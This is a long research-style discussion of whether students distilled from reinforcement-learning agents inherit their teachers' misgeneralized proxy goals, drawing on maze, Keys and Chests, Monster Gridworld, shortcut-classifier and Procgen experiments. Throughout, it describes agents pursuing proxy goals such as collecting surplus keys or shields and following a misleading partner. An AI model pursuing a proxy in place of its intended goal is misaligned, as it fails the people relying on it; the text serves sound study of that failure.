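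A single move in a distinguishing level can change the odds between the two goals. Suppose the mouse stands at a fork with the corner to the left and the cheese to the right, and a corner-seeker goes left with probability 0.95 and a cheese-seeker with probability 0.05. A recorded move to the left then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. An observer who began with even odds would now be 95% sure that the teacher seeks the corner. A second such move would raise the combined ratio to 361 and the observer's confidence to more than 99.7%.

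Training adjusts a student network's weights to lower its average loss instead of weighing hypotheses in this way, so the student can ignore rare levels, much as an agent trained on reward can under Theorem 1. Suppose a student copies the corner-seeker perfectly everywhere except at such forks, where it acts like the cheese-seeker. Its expected behavior cloning loss is then about 2.65 higher at each fork. But if only one recorded move in 10,000 comes from a fork, the average loss rises by less than 0.0003. Training may well stop before correcting such a small error, even though an ideal observer would need only one or two of those moves to identify the goal.

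However, the thresholds of 10% and 1% for agents trained on reward may not apply to students. An agent that passes the cheese and ends in the corner gets no reward and no information about which move was wrong, whereas a student has a label for every move. The behavior cloning loss also has no upper limit, so a student that is very confident in the wrong direction has a loss far above 2.65. Both differences suggest that students could learn from a smaller share of distinguishing levels, but finding out how much smaller requires an experiment.

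### How a goal can leak from non-distinguishing levels

Two real teachers will rarely act exactly alike, even on non-distinguishing levels. Part of the reason is that the definition concerns reward. It guarantees that pursuing the proxy costs nothing, which is a weaker condition than both teachers making the same moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't require a path from the mouse to the cheese, so Cheese in the Corner has four kinds of level:

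| Position of the cheese | Class of level | Best moves for the corner | Best moves for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, within reach | Non-distinguishing | A shortest path to the corner | A shortest path to the corner |
| In the corner, walled off | Non-distinguishing | All equally good | All equally good |
| Elsewhere, within reach | Distinguishing | A shortest path to the corner, if there is one | A shortest path to the cheese |
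| Elsewhere, walled off | Non-distinguishing | A shortest path to the corner, if there is one | All equally good |

Sorting demonstrations by the formal definition can mislead on levels in the last row, where the cheese is unreachable. No policy can earn any reward on these levels, so they count as non-distinguishing, yet a corner-seeker will still walk to the corner when the cheese is visible somewhere else. About 7% of the levels from the program that places cheese at random are of this kind.

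Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the corner levels. A teacher's actions there have never affected its reward, so two teachers may behave quite differently. These levels also supply a disproportionate share of the recorded moves, because the mouse wanders for the full 128 steps. If a solvable maze takes 15 steps on average, the unsolvable ones would supply about 65% of all recorded moves. An experimenter can avoid this by checking each level for a path to the cheese and leaving out those without one.

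Equally short paths are harder to remove. A mouse that has to go three squares up and three squares left across open floor has 20 shortest routes. A corner-seeker might learn to follow the outer wall and a cheese-seeker to approach diagonally, even though both routes are the same length. The mazes that Langosco and colleagues used don't have this problem, since they contain only one direct route to each square.

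A teacher's mistakes can carry information in either kind of maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.999, so a two-step detour lowers the return by only about 0.2%, and training does little to discourage it. The two teachers may also recover differently after a wrong turn. Keeping only walks that follow a shortest path removes most of these differences, but it also removes examples that could teach a student to recover from its own mistakes.

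Soft labels can reveal the goal even if both teachers always prefer the same move. Suppose that at a typical square the corner-seeker gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and the cheese-seeker gives it 0.85, with the rest on "left". Soft labels show this difference immediately. If the record holds only moves sampled from these probabilities, an observer needs about 270 moves on average to get as much evidence as one move at the fork provides, so a record of many thousands of moves could contain plenty of evidence. A record of only the teacher's top choices would contain none of this evidence.

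Two corner-seekers trained from different seeds will also break ties and make mistakes in different ways, so evidence that identifies a teacher doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. To learn about the goal, a student would need a pattern that corner-seekers share and cheese-seekers lack. An experimenter can look for one by training several teachers of each kind and testing whether a classifier can predict new teachers' goals from their moves on corner levels alone.

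## Keys, chests and shields: proxy goals that are partly right

Reaching the corner of a cheese maze earns reward only because the cheese is there in training. Other proxy goals are real steps toward the reward. An agent needs keys to open chests, and it needs shields when monsters are after it. Collecting these items helps up to a point, but the agent goes wrong by continuing to collect them after it has enough. A student of such an agent could inherit all of this excess collecting, some of it, or none.

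### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests, a maze game in which the agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by looking for keys and opening whatever chests it came across. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those too, with a chest still unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. One reason they suggest is that the agent finds keys more often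 than it receives the reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game on the 13-by-13 grid of their cheese mazes. Their usual training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, which takes every key on a training level but only three of the ten on a test level. The attempt ends when the mouse has opened three chests or after 128 steps. The input shows collected keys on a separate grid, so the mouse is less likely to confuse them with keys in the maze.

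Here α is the share of training levels with many keys. Ordinary training produced agents that overvalued keys until α reached about 10%. This is roughly the same threshold as in Cheese in the Corner, even though training lasted 400 million steps instead of 200 million. These agents still did well on levels with few keys. Agents trained only on levels with many keys (α = 100%) did not do well on levels with few, so they would make poor comparison teachers. An agent from the 10% runs would be better.

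The regret-based methods, which look for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return, worked less well here than in the cheese mazes. One version estimates the best possible return on a level from the highest return so far. But an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to offer little to learn. With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training. The same method worked at every positive α when Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the exact best return, which they found by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

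Even the training levels may reveal a preference for keys, because an agent that values keys for their own sake tends to collect them before opening a closer chest. With the same discount factor as in the cheese mazes, detours for keys that delayed all three chests by 35 steps would reduce the return by only about 3.4%. A student could therefore collect several useless keys and still score almost as well as one that collects none, so an experimenter has to count the keys. An agent loses much more return if it runs out of time with chests unopened, which probably explains the low returns at small α.

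### Shields after the last monster

Whether the proxy is harmful depends on the number of keys and chests in Keys and Chests, and on how much of the episode has passed in Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues. Monster Gridworld starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and one shield disappear. The agent sees the whole grid and can carry up to ten shields. Its best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

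Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, left out the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents had little experience of a grid without them. In the tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests they were running into them by accident.

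The 25-step agents still went after some apples. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them, and place these agents in the middle. The training rewards could have been enough to distinguish the two ends, since the agents ate some apples and never earned a point for picking up a shield. But in a 25-step episode, always preferring shields reduces reward too little for training to rule it out.

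In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah recalled that the team had to adjust the game quite a bit to get this result. At first, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields. In the final version, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agents can't simply outrun them. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce such a goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Anyone who changes the game to suit a student should check that the teacher still collects too many shields.

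### A partner that leads the wrong way

According to Shah's comment, the team needed no such adjustments to find the agent that follows a partner from one colored sphere to the next, even when the partner visits them in the wrong order. Following is a useful means, like collecting keys, because a reliable partner shows the agent the right order, which it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone. The agent never earned a reward for following itself, although a separate training task required its network to predict the partner's relative position. For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner in the game throughout and tried good, random and deliberately bad partners in 100 runs each.

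The agent has learned to imitate its partner, so a test of students would involve imitation at two levels. The agent copies its partner's route within an episode while its weights stay fixed, whereas a student would learn to copy the agent's moves by changing its own weights. If every recorded partner is reliable, the student could learn to follow any partner or to follow one only while the rewards stay positive, since both rules fit the records. If some recorded episodes have no partner, the agent has to try spheres in them and change course after a penalty. A student might learn from these episodes to abandon a bad partner, though the teacher also trained on such episodes and did not learn to do so.

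A student could also follow less closely because it is less skilled. It needs a memory to continue after the partner disappears, and unless the experimenter adds the prediction task, it gets no extra practice at tracking the partner. Its behavior with a good partner provides a baseline. Suppose 60% of its visits to spheres match the good partner's order. If 60% also match the bad partner's order, the student probably follows both equally, with limited skill. If only 20% match the bad partner's order, it has learned to be more selective about which partner it follows. An experimenter could create an already selective teacher for comparison by training one with a wider range of partners, a remedy the original agent's developers suggested.

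### How much of the goal passes on

When a proxy is partly right, a yes-or-no measure misses most of what a student might inherit. Shah and colleagues devised a graded score for another game, Tree Gridworld, where the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down and trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Chopping faster is an improvement for a beginner, but in most copies of the game the agent went on to chop down every tree. The score, called affinity, is

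$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n^{\pi} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

where each ρ is the reward from 200 steps on a grid with n trees, for the tested policy π, for a random policy and for one that always goes for trees. In this test a felled tree reappears at once. A score of 0 means that the agent chops no more than a random policy does, and 1 means that it chops as fast as the greedy one. Late in training, the agent scored near 0 with up to six trees and much higher with seven or more. An average over all grids would have hidden this change.

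The same formula works for shields picked up after the last monster disappears. Suppose a random policy picks up 4, a policy that always goes for shields 24, the teacher 16 and the student 10. The teacher then scores 0.6 and the student 0.3. Telling whether the student inherited only part of the goal also requires counting apples. If the teacher ate 8 apples and the student 5, shields made up two-thirds of what each collected, and the student may just be slower. If the student ate 14 apples, it collected as much as the teacher overall and had a weaker preference for shields.

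Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the average number of keys that the mouse carries during an attempt at Keys and Chests. There are never more than three chests to open, so an average above three suggests that the mouse overvalues keys. This average rose as α fell and the agents' returns on the test levels dropped. But it depends on how long the mouse holds its keys as well as how many it takes, and a lost mouse may collect keys by accident.

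It is more exact to count a key as surplus if the mouse already holds enough for all the chests it can still reach. Hiding the remaining keys at that point shows how many surplus keys the mouse picks up by accident, much as the invisible coin does in CoinRun. Hiding them shouldn't change the mouse's behavior much in other ways, because mazes with no keys left also occur in training.

As in the cheese mazes, an experimenter should also compare student and teacher level by level, because a student that takes all seven surplus keys on half the levels and none on the rest can have the same average as one that takes three or four on every level.

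A student that starts from a pretrained model may already prefer keys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in grids where it needed a key to unlock a door, and it succeeded every time. Yet objects that looked like goals but served no purpose also influenced its moves. The paper conjectures that the model had learned associations in training, such as between keys and progress in games.

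A student that inherits half of the teacher's wrong goal may do more than half of the damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that even slightly confusing a means with an end can lead to severe misalignment in some environments. In these environments, the agent can't often visit highly rewarding states, but it can often visit other states that have high value and well-below-average rewards. Keys and Chests fits this description only loosely. Each chest gives a reward only once and keys give none, but the keys run out. If new keys kept appearing, even a student with a weak preference for them might put off opening the last chest until time ran out.

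### Recordings that stop at the last monster

In Monster Gridworld, the length of the recorded episodes determines whether the teacher's moves reveal its proxy goal. Suppose an experimenter records one agent trained on 25-step episodes and another trained on 200-step episodes, and both act alike while monsters are present. If the last monster disappears at step 60 and the recording stops there, it could have come from either agent.

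Now suppose the recording continues to step 80. Without monsters, let a shield make up 60% of the 25-step agent's pickups and 20% of the 200-step agent's, with apples making up the rest. In the extra 20 steps, the recorded agent picks up three shields and two apples. Each shield multiplies the odds in favor of the 25-step agent by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each apple multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Together the pickups give

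$$3^3 \times 0.5^2 = 6.75$$

An observer who began with even odds would now be about 87% sure that the recording came from the 25-step agent. A second episode with the same pickups would raise this to about 98%. The evidence builds more slowly than at a fork in a cheese maze because an agent with a partial proxy still eats apples, and each apple lowers the odds that the recording came from that agent.

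The shorter recording is a better test of inheritance because it contains no examples of a teacher collecting useless shields. If a student of the 25-step agent still collects shields on an empty grid and a student of the 200-step agent doesn't, the difference must come from the teachers' earlier moves.

Stopping the recording at the last monster may still be too late. Each monster uses up one shield, so an agent that has three shields and faces one monster doesn't need a fourth. At that point a 200-step agent might switch to apples while a 25-step agent keeps collecting shields. If monsters never return, extra shields are surplus once the agent has picked up as many as there were monsters at the start. The recording should therefore stop at the fifth shield, however many the agent has already used. This gives the student fewer examples of the later stages, so the experimenter would have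 to check that the student can still cope with the last few monsters.

The two teachers may also act differently right from the first step. Destroying the monsters early leaves an agent trained on 200 steps a long time to collect apples safely, but leaves an agent trained on 25 steps almost none.

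## Classifiers with planted shortcuts: what distillation passes on

The agents in CoinRun, the cheese mazes and Monster Gridworld all learned from reward, so their behavior doesn't show what an imitator would learn from them. Researchers have tested imitation more directly with classifiers, networks that sort pictures or strings of bits into classes. The researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, an easy cue that indicates the right class during training but not in the tests. They then check whether a student relies on the same cue as its teacher.

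Wu, Lubana and colleagues ran an unusually systematic experiment of this kind. They presented it at a workshop in 2023 and published it in the proceedings as *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024).

### When two networks use the same cue

Wu and colleagues treat each input as the product of a few underlying factors, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. Let z be the list of factors, g the process that turns them into an input, and f the network. The network uses a set of factors I as its mechanism on that input if

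$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

This means the output doesn't change when the other factors vary, as long as the factors in I keep their values. If a network outputs "cow" for a cow's shape on any background, shape is its mechanism. The formula still holds if more factors are added to I, so the smallest set that satisfies it is the informative one.

Wu and colleagues count knowledge transfer as successful if student and teacher give the same outputs on counterfactual inputs, which an experimenter makes by changing chosen factors and leaving the rest alone. The invisible coin in CoinRun is an example of such a change. They also use a looser criterion, which requires only that both networks ignore the same changes. Two networks that respond only to the background would meet it even if one labeled grass "cow" and the other labeled it "sheep".

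### Dominoes images and parity strings

A Dominoes image joins a small color photograph from CIFAR-10 to a grey picture of a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets have ten classes, and the two pictures have the same class number, so every cat comes with a dress and every ship with a bag. A box of random pixels also covers part of the photograph, in a position that depends on the class. The real task is to recognize the photograph, and the clothing and the box are shortcuts.

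Each data set contains at least one of the three cues, which makes seven possible sets. Wu and colleagues trained teachers on each set and distilled every teacher into students on all seven, which gives 49 pairings. They also tested every student on all seven sets, so each distillation loss has 343 test values, and they repeated everything with three seeds. The 343 values are not independent, since seven come from each student. Teachers and students were all ResNet-18s, a common image network, so a student had the capacity to copy its teacher exactly. The students learned only from the teacher's output probabilities, without the true labels.

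The parity task uses strings of zeros and ones. Control bits select one of several groups of bits, and the label is the selected group's parity, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. A few other bits can supply a shortcut. When it is on, their parity always equals the label, so the network can ignore the rest of the string.

The parity teachers learned the hard task without the shortcut. Wu and colleagues then varied the share of the students' strings in which the shortcut was on. The remaining strings serve the same purpose as distinguishing levels, because the two rules can give different answers only on those strings.

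### What students learn from outputs alone

When the box was present in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photograph. The student might well have chosen the box even if its teacher had used only the photograph, so this result doesn't show that it inherited the teacher's shortcut. The teacher preferred the box because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on whichever cue allows the simplest rule, and the student has the same bias.

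A student can also learn a cue that its teacher never used. Suppose a teacher classifies images only by their boxes, and its student trains on images with both boxes and clothing. When an image contains a dress and a box in the "cat" position, the teacher answers "cat", and the student can learn that dresses mean "cat". Wu and colleagues observed students learning the clothing cue and call the effect secondary transfer. Similarly, a maze student could learn to seek the cheese from a corner-seeking teacher's moves.

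In the parity task, the students learned the hard rule at every share tested except 100%, when every string contained the shortcut. This held for a simple layered network and for a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Students took longer when more strings contained the shortcut, so an experimenter who stopped early could mistake slow learning for a lasting preference for the shortcut. These results fit the idea that a student can learn from rarer exceptions than an agent trained on reward. They don't provide a threshold for mazes, and Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from their results to other data.

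An experiment with more realistic images shows how far a student can depart from a good teacher. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled networks that recognized a thousand kinds of object into students meant to tell apart five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the students' training pictures, using a different digit for each kind of bird. In the test pictures, the digits were random.

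| Teacher network | Teacher's test accuracy with digits | Student trained without digits | Student trained with a digit on every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 32.0% |
| ViTB16 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 24.0% |

A student that looked only at the digits would score 20%, because a random digit matches the bird one time in five. The weakest student's 24.0% is roughly what it would score if it followed the digit on 94% of pictures and recognized birds normally on the rest. Its teacher was almost never misled by the digits, so the student can't have inherited this shortcut. It learned to match a good teacher on pictures where the digit and the bird gave the same answer, and it learned to use the digit because that was easier.

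### The teacher's shortcut or the student's own

If both teacher and student rely on a shortcut, the natural control is a network of the student's size trained on the same data without a teacher. Abbasi (2026) included this control in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*. The classifiers identify which of 102 web services an encrypted internet connection belongs to. The teacher has about 2.3 million weights and the student about 100,000. Abbasi added an artificial cue that pointed to the right class with a chosen reliability and was otherwise random. The figures below show how many points a network's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell when the cue pointed to a wrong class instead of the right one.

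| Reliability of the cue in training | Teacher | Student-sized network without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 10.3 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| 100% | 80.0 | 94.5 | 87.0 |

At a reliability of 90%, the distilled student relied on the cue almost twice as much as its teacher. The network trained without a teacher (middle column) relied on it nearly as much as the distilled student, so the result doesn't show that distillation amplified the teacher's fault. Abbasi attributes the difference to size. The distilled student was also trained on the true labels, which had a tenth of the weight in its loss, so its training depended less on the teacher than in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

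*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) made the same comparison for teachers trained to resist shortcuts. On text and image tasks, students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged on data where the shortcuts failed. Students did better on familiar data than networks of the same size trained without a teacher, and about the same on data where the shortcuts failed. They inherited resistance to shortcuts best from teachers of similar size, and a larger teacher sometimes made a small student worse.

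A shortcut-reliant teacher can still affect students that couldn't have learned the shortcut. Abbasi trained students on inputs that never contained the artificial cue. Those with a shortcut-reliant teacher were slightly more overconfident than those with a clean one, but their accuracy was unchanged.

Abbasi also distilled students from two teachers that differed only in their seeds. Each student's ranking of connections, from familiar to unfamiliar, moved closer to its own teacher's than to the other's, by about 0.02 in correlation. Students trained on hard labels from a group of such teachers showed no comparable shift. The shift is small, and Abbasi made these comparisons after seeing the main results, but it supports the suspicion that soft labels can carry information about a particular teacher that its top choices don't.

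Even soft labels don't always carry this information. Abbasi's result came from training at a temperature of 4, which means dividing the networks' raw scores by 4 before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the probabilities, so less likely classes count for more. At a temperature of 1, the teachers were so confident that their soft labels were almost hard labels, and the students showed no shift toward their own teachers. A maze teacher that is nearly certain of every move could pose the same problem. Raising the temperature isn't a reliable fix, because Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, found that it made students resemble their teachers less.

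Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 networks on images, sound and text. They compared ordinary students with two kinds of control. One was trained like the teacher but received the data in a different order, and the other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. Ordinary students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did, and sometimes not at all. Where the resemblance was substantial, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers more than with its right ones.

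That imbalance is partly expected, because accurate networks already agree on most right answers. If a control matches 95% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, distillation can add at most 5 percentage points of agreement on the right answers but up to 60 on the wrong ones. The extra shared errors still came from the teacher, since the controls made fewer of them. But Mason-Williams and colleagues measured these errors on ordinary test data, where no planted cue had changed its meaning, so their results don't show that a student would share its teacher's errors after such a change.

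*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* also concluded that existing methods can indirectly pass on properties other than skill, such as how the teacher locates objects, which deceptive images fool it and which changes to a picture it ignores. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that students take only skill from their teachers and get their faults elsewhere. It does suggest that a simple cue in the student's own data can outweigh what the teacher's outputs convey.

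### Matching more than the outputs

If outputs on the training data leave several rules open, an obvious remedy is to show the student more of the teacher. Jacobian matching shows it how the teacher's outputs would respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with one entry for every pair of output and pixel, which measures how fast that output changes with that pixel. The method adds a penalty for differences between the two networks' tables:

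$$L(x) = L_{\text{distill}}(x) + \lambda \, \lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x) \rVert^2$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) showed that this amounts to matching the teacher's outputs on noisy copies of each input. To see why, treat both networks as linear close to x, and add independent noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ² to every pixel. The expected squared difference between their outputs is then

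$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_S(x+\xi) - f_T(x+\xi) \rVert^2 = \lVert f_S(x) - f_T(x) \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary matching and the second is the Jacobian penalty. A student that relied on the box while its teacher relied on the photograph could match the teacher's answers, but the second term would penalize it because its output would depend on different pixels from the teacher's.

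The effects in Wu and colleagues' Dominoes experiment were subtle. Students were less likely to learn a cue that only their own data contained, and somewhat more likely to do well on a cue that only the teacher's data had contained. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when both had trained on the same set of cues, but further away when the sets differed. The benefit was clearer in the parity task, where students of the clean teachers learned the hard rule in fewer steps, though they still needed some strings without the shortcut.

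Contrastive distillation works on the features in a network's last layer before the output. A small auxiliary network h, the critic, receives one feature vector from the teacher and one from the student, and estimates the probability that both came from the same picture. With $u_T$ and $u_S$ for the two vectors, and N mismatched pairs for every matched pair, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[\log h(u_T, u_S)] + N \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[\log(1 - h(u_T, u_S))]$$

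The student and the critic train together, and the student can raise this value by making its features reveal more about the teacher's.

Of the three losses, this one brought the student's output probabilities closest to the teacher's. It strongly suppressed the box cue when only one of the two data sets contained it, but students still learned the cue when both did. It also lowered accuracy by about 40%, so some of the apparent resistance to shortcuts may come from students learning less overall. Wu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data and think that longer training might eliminate the drop in accuracy.

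Later methods match several internal layers at once. SubDistill, which Chormai and colleagues tested on their bird pictures, first identifies the parts of each teacher layer that matter for the task and then aligns the student's layers with them. With a digit on every training picture, its students scored 86.4%, 66.9% and 58.3%, compared with 45.6%, 32.0% and 24.0% for plain distillation. The experimenters tuned every method on held-out pictures with random digits, help that a student limited to corner mazes wouldn't get. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) likewise found that a teacher trained on clean medical images protects a student from shortcuts better through its middle layers than through its final layer alone.

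All these methods use clean teachers to keep students away from shortcuts. With a corner-seeking teacher, they might push students toward the shortcut instead. If the teacher's move probabilities barely change when the cheese signal does, Jacobian matching would train the student to ignore the cheese too, even in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. If the student then went to the corner, that would be weak evidence of what imitation alone passes on, because the student would have learned from the teacher's sensitivities as well as its behavior.

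### From classifiers to agents

A shortcut resembles a proxy goal because the training data don't determine which rule a network learns. If a box and a photograph always indicate the same class, a classifier can rely on either, just as a maze agent can learn to seek either the corner or the cheese if the cheese is always in the corner. The classifier results therefore give good reason to expect that a student's own biases will matter in mazes too, but they are much weaker evidence about which rule those biases will favor. The position of a box is clearly easier for a classifier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs. A maze student has to learn routes from recorded moves, and the route to a corner isn't obviously simpler to learn than the route to a visible piece of cheese.

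Experiments on classifiers also can't distinguish inheriting a goal from copying surface behavior. A classifier that relies on the box gives one answer, whereas an agent must make many correct moves in a row to reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze. That skill is what makes goal misgeneralization more than a bad habit, and the Dominoes task requires nothing like it. A classifier's mistakes also can't compound, because its answer doesn't affect the next picture.

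The tests also differ. Wu and colleagues removed cues from the Dominoes images, which shows whether a network can use the remaining ones. Their students scored high on the box alone, but that doesn't show what the students would do if the box indicated "cat" and the photograph showed a ship. Abbasi's reversed cue and Chormai and colleagues' random digits do create such conflicts, and so does a distinguishing level. The maze equivalent of removing a cue would be a maze with no cheese. A student that walked to the corner there might still turn toward the cheese if it saw some.

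## Imitators and reinforcement learners on unseen levels

Students can act differently from their teachers on new levels even in ordinary games, where nobody has arranged for a proxy goal to match the reward. To test for goal inheritance, an experimenter has to know how large these differences usually are and what causes them.

### Students of PPO agents on Procgen

Procgen is a collection of 16 games, including CoinRun, with procedurally generated levels. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on only 10 levels of a game and used them as teachers. A student with fresh weights then learned to match the teacher's move probabilities in states the teacher had visited. On new levels, the students clearly outscored their teachers in five games (BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber), but the effect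 varied a great deal from game to game.

Lyle and colleagues used the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so that it averages over the student's moves instead of the teacher's. This version penalizes a student only slightly for dropping moves that its teacher rarely chooses. If the teacher goes up with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, a student that always goes up has a loss of only about 0.11, while the usual version of the loss would be infinite. They also gave the student a bonus for varied choices, which counteracts this effect. Still, soft labels might reveal a teacher's goal through its less likely moves, so the direction of the loss could affect what a student inherits.

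Their explanation for the better scores is that the students skipped a harmful stage of the teachers' training. The harm comes from temporal difference learning, the step-by-step comparison of estimates that trains a PPO critic. Lyle and colleagues split the error in these estimates into patterns across the states of the game. For a critic with a separate entry for every state, the error $e_i$ in pattern i shrinks over training time t as

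$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, \exp\left(-(1 - \gamma\lambda_i)\,t\right)$$

where γ is the discount factor and $\lambda_i$ measures how smoothly the pattern changes as the agent moves. It is 1 for a pattern with the same value everywhere and −1 for one that is expected to change sign at every step. With γ = 0.99, the error in the flipping pattern halves after about 0.35 units of time, and the error in the constant pattern after about 69. The critic therefore learns abrupt differences between neighboring states long before it gets the overall level right.

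Lyle and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on such jagged targets learns to treat each state separately, which helps it fit the training levels but not new ones. To measure this, they took a training step on one state and recorded how much the network's output changed on other states. Early in training, critics with their own network showed less of this spillover than networks that trained as both actor and critic. In ordinary PPO the actor and critic share layers, so the critic's training can affect the policy. A student has no critic to train in this way, and its targets don't change while it learns.

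If this is right, students should have smoother policies than their teachers and may keep the teacher's habits on a wider range of unfamiliar levels. A student of the corner-seeking mouse could then reach the corner more reliably than the mouse it imitated.

The result that Lyle and colleagues found consistently concerns the generalization gap, the difference between an agent's scores on training levels and on new ones. The students' gap was no larger than their teachers', and often smaller. But a student can also narrow the gap by doing worse on the training levels. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, trained teachers on 200 levels each of four Procgen games, with five seeds per game. These are the average scores for teachers and for students of the same size that learned from the teachers' own play:

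| Game | Teacher, training levels | Teacher, new levels | Student, training levels | Student, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 7.29 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.06 |
| Jumper | 8.39 | 5.34 | 8.22 | 5.57 |
| Miner | 6.64 | 4.57 | 2.34 | 1.87 |
| Ninja | 6.38 | 4.44 | 4.55 | 4.10 |

In Ninja, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 0.45, although the student did worse than its teacher on both kinds of level. The student beat its teacher on new levels only in Jumper. In Miner, the student hardly learned the game, so its behavior on new levels would be poor evidence about anything it inherited.

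Several differences between the experiments could explain why Lyle and colleagues' students did better. Their teachers had seen 10 levels, compared with 200 for Spigler's, and probably left more room for improvement. Spigler's teachers used separate networks for the actor and the critic, so the critic's training couldn't harm the policy in the way Lyle and colleagues describe. Spigler's students trained for 2 million steps, which may have been too few for Miner, while the teachers trained for 30 million.

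Larger students also scored higher on new levels. Averaged over the four games, students with about a quarter of the teacher's weights reached 72% of its score, students of the same size as the teacher 84%, and students about seven times as large 91%. Spigler also trained the large network on reward alone, and it reached 71%. A test of inheritance needs a comparison agent like this one, but if it had only the students' 2 million steps, its low score mostly reflects how much faster networks learn by imitation than from reward.

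### Who visits the states

All these students learned from states that the teacher had visited. An experimenter can instead let the student play and ask the teacher what it would do in each state the student reaches. The loss for one state stays the same, and only the choice of states changes:

$$L_q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here q is the policy that picks the moves while the states are collected. Distillation is teacher-driven if q is the teacher's policy and student-driven if q is the student's.

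A corner maze might fork near the start, with a left branch that leads to the corner and a right branch that ends after five squares. A well-trained teacher always turns left, so the records contain no moves from the last square of the right branch. A student that turns right by mistake may reach that square and stay there. A student with a 2% chance of leaving the teacher's route at each step will leave it at least once in about 55% of 40-step walks. Under student-driven distillation, the teacher supplies its move probabilities for the dead end too, and the student can learn to turn back.

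Czarnecki and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 random 20-by-20 grid worlds with walls, rewards and squares that ended the attempt. Student-driven distillation produced students that matched their teachers more closely in the states the students visited. These students stored a separate policy for every state, so training on one square taught them nothing about another. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of covering more states, but not how a neural network would generalize from them.

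In Spigler's experiments, students the same size as the teacher reached 84% of the teacher's score on new levels when the teacher chose the states, and 88% when the student chose them. The two estimates overlap within their margins of error, but smaller and larger students improved by similar amounts. Scores rose from 5.06 to 5.55 on CoinRun and from 1.87 to 2.51 on Miner, but dropped slightly on Jumper. Spigler also observed that students trained on states the teacher chose soon matched their teachers on the teachers' trajectories, but did much worse when they had to act for themselves.

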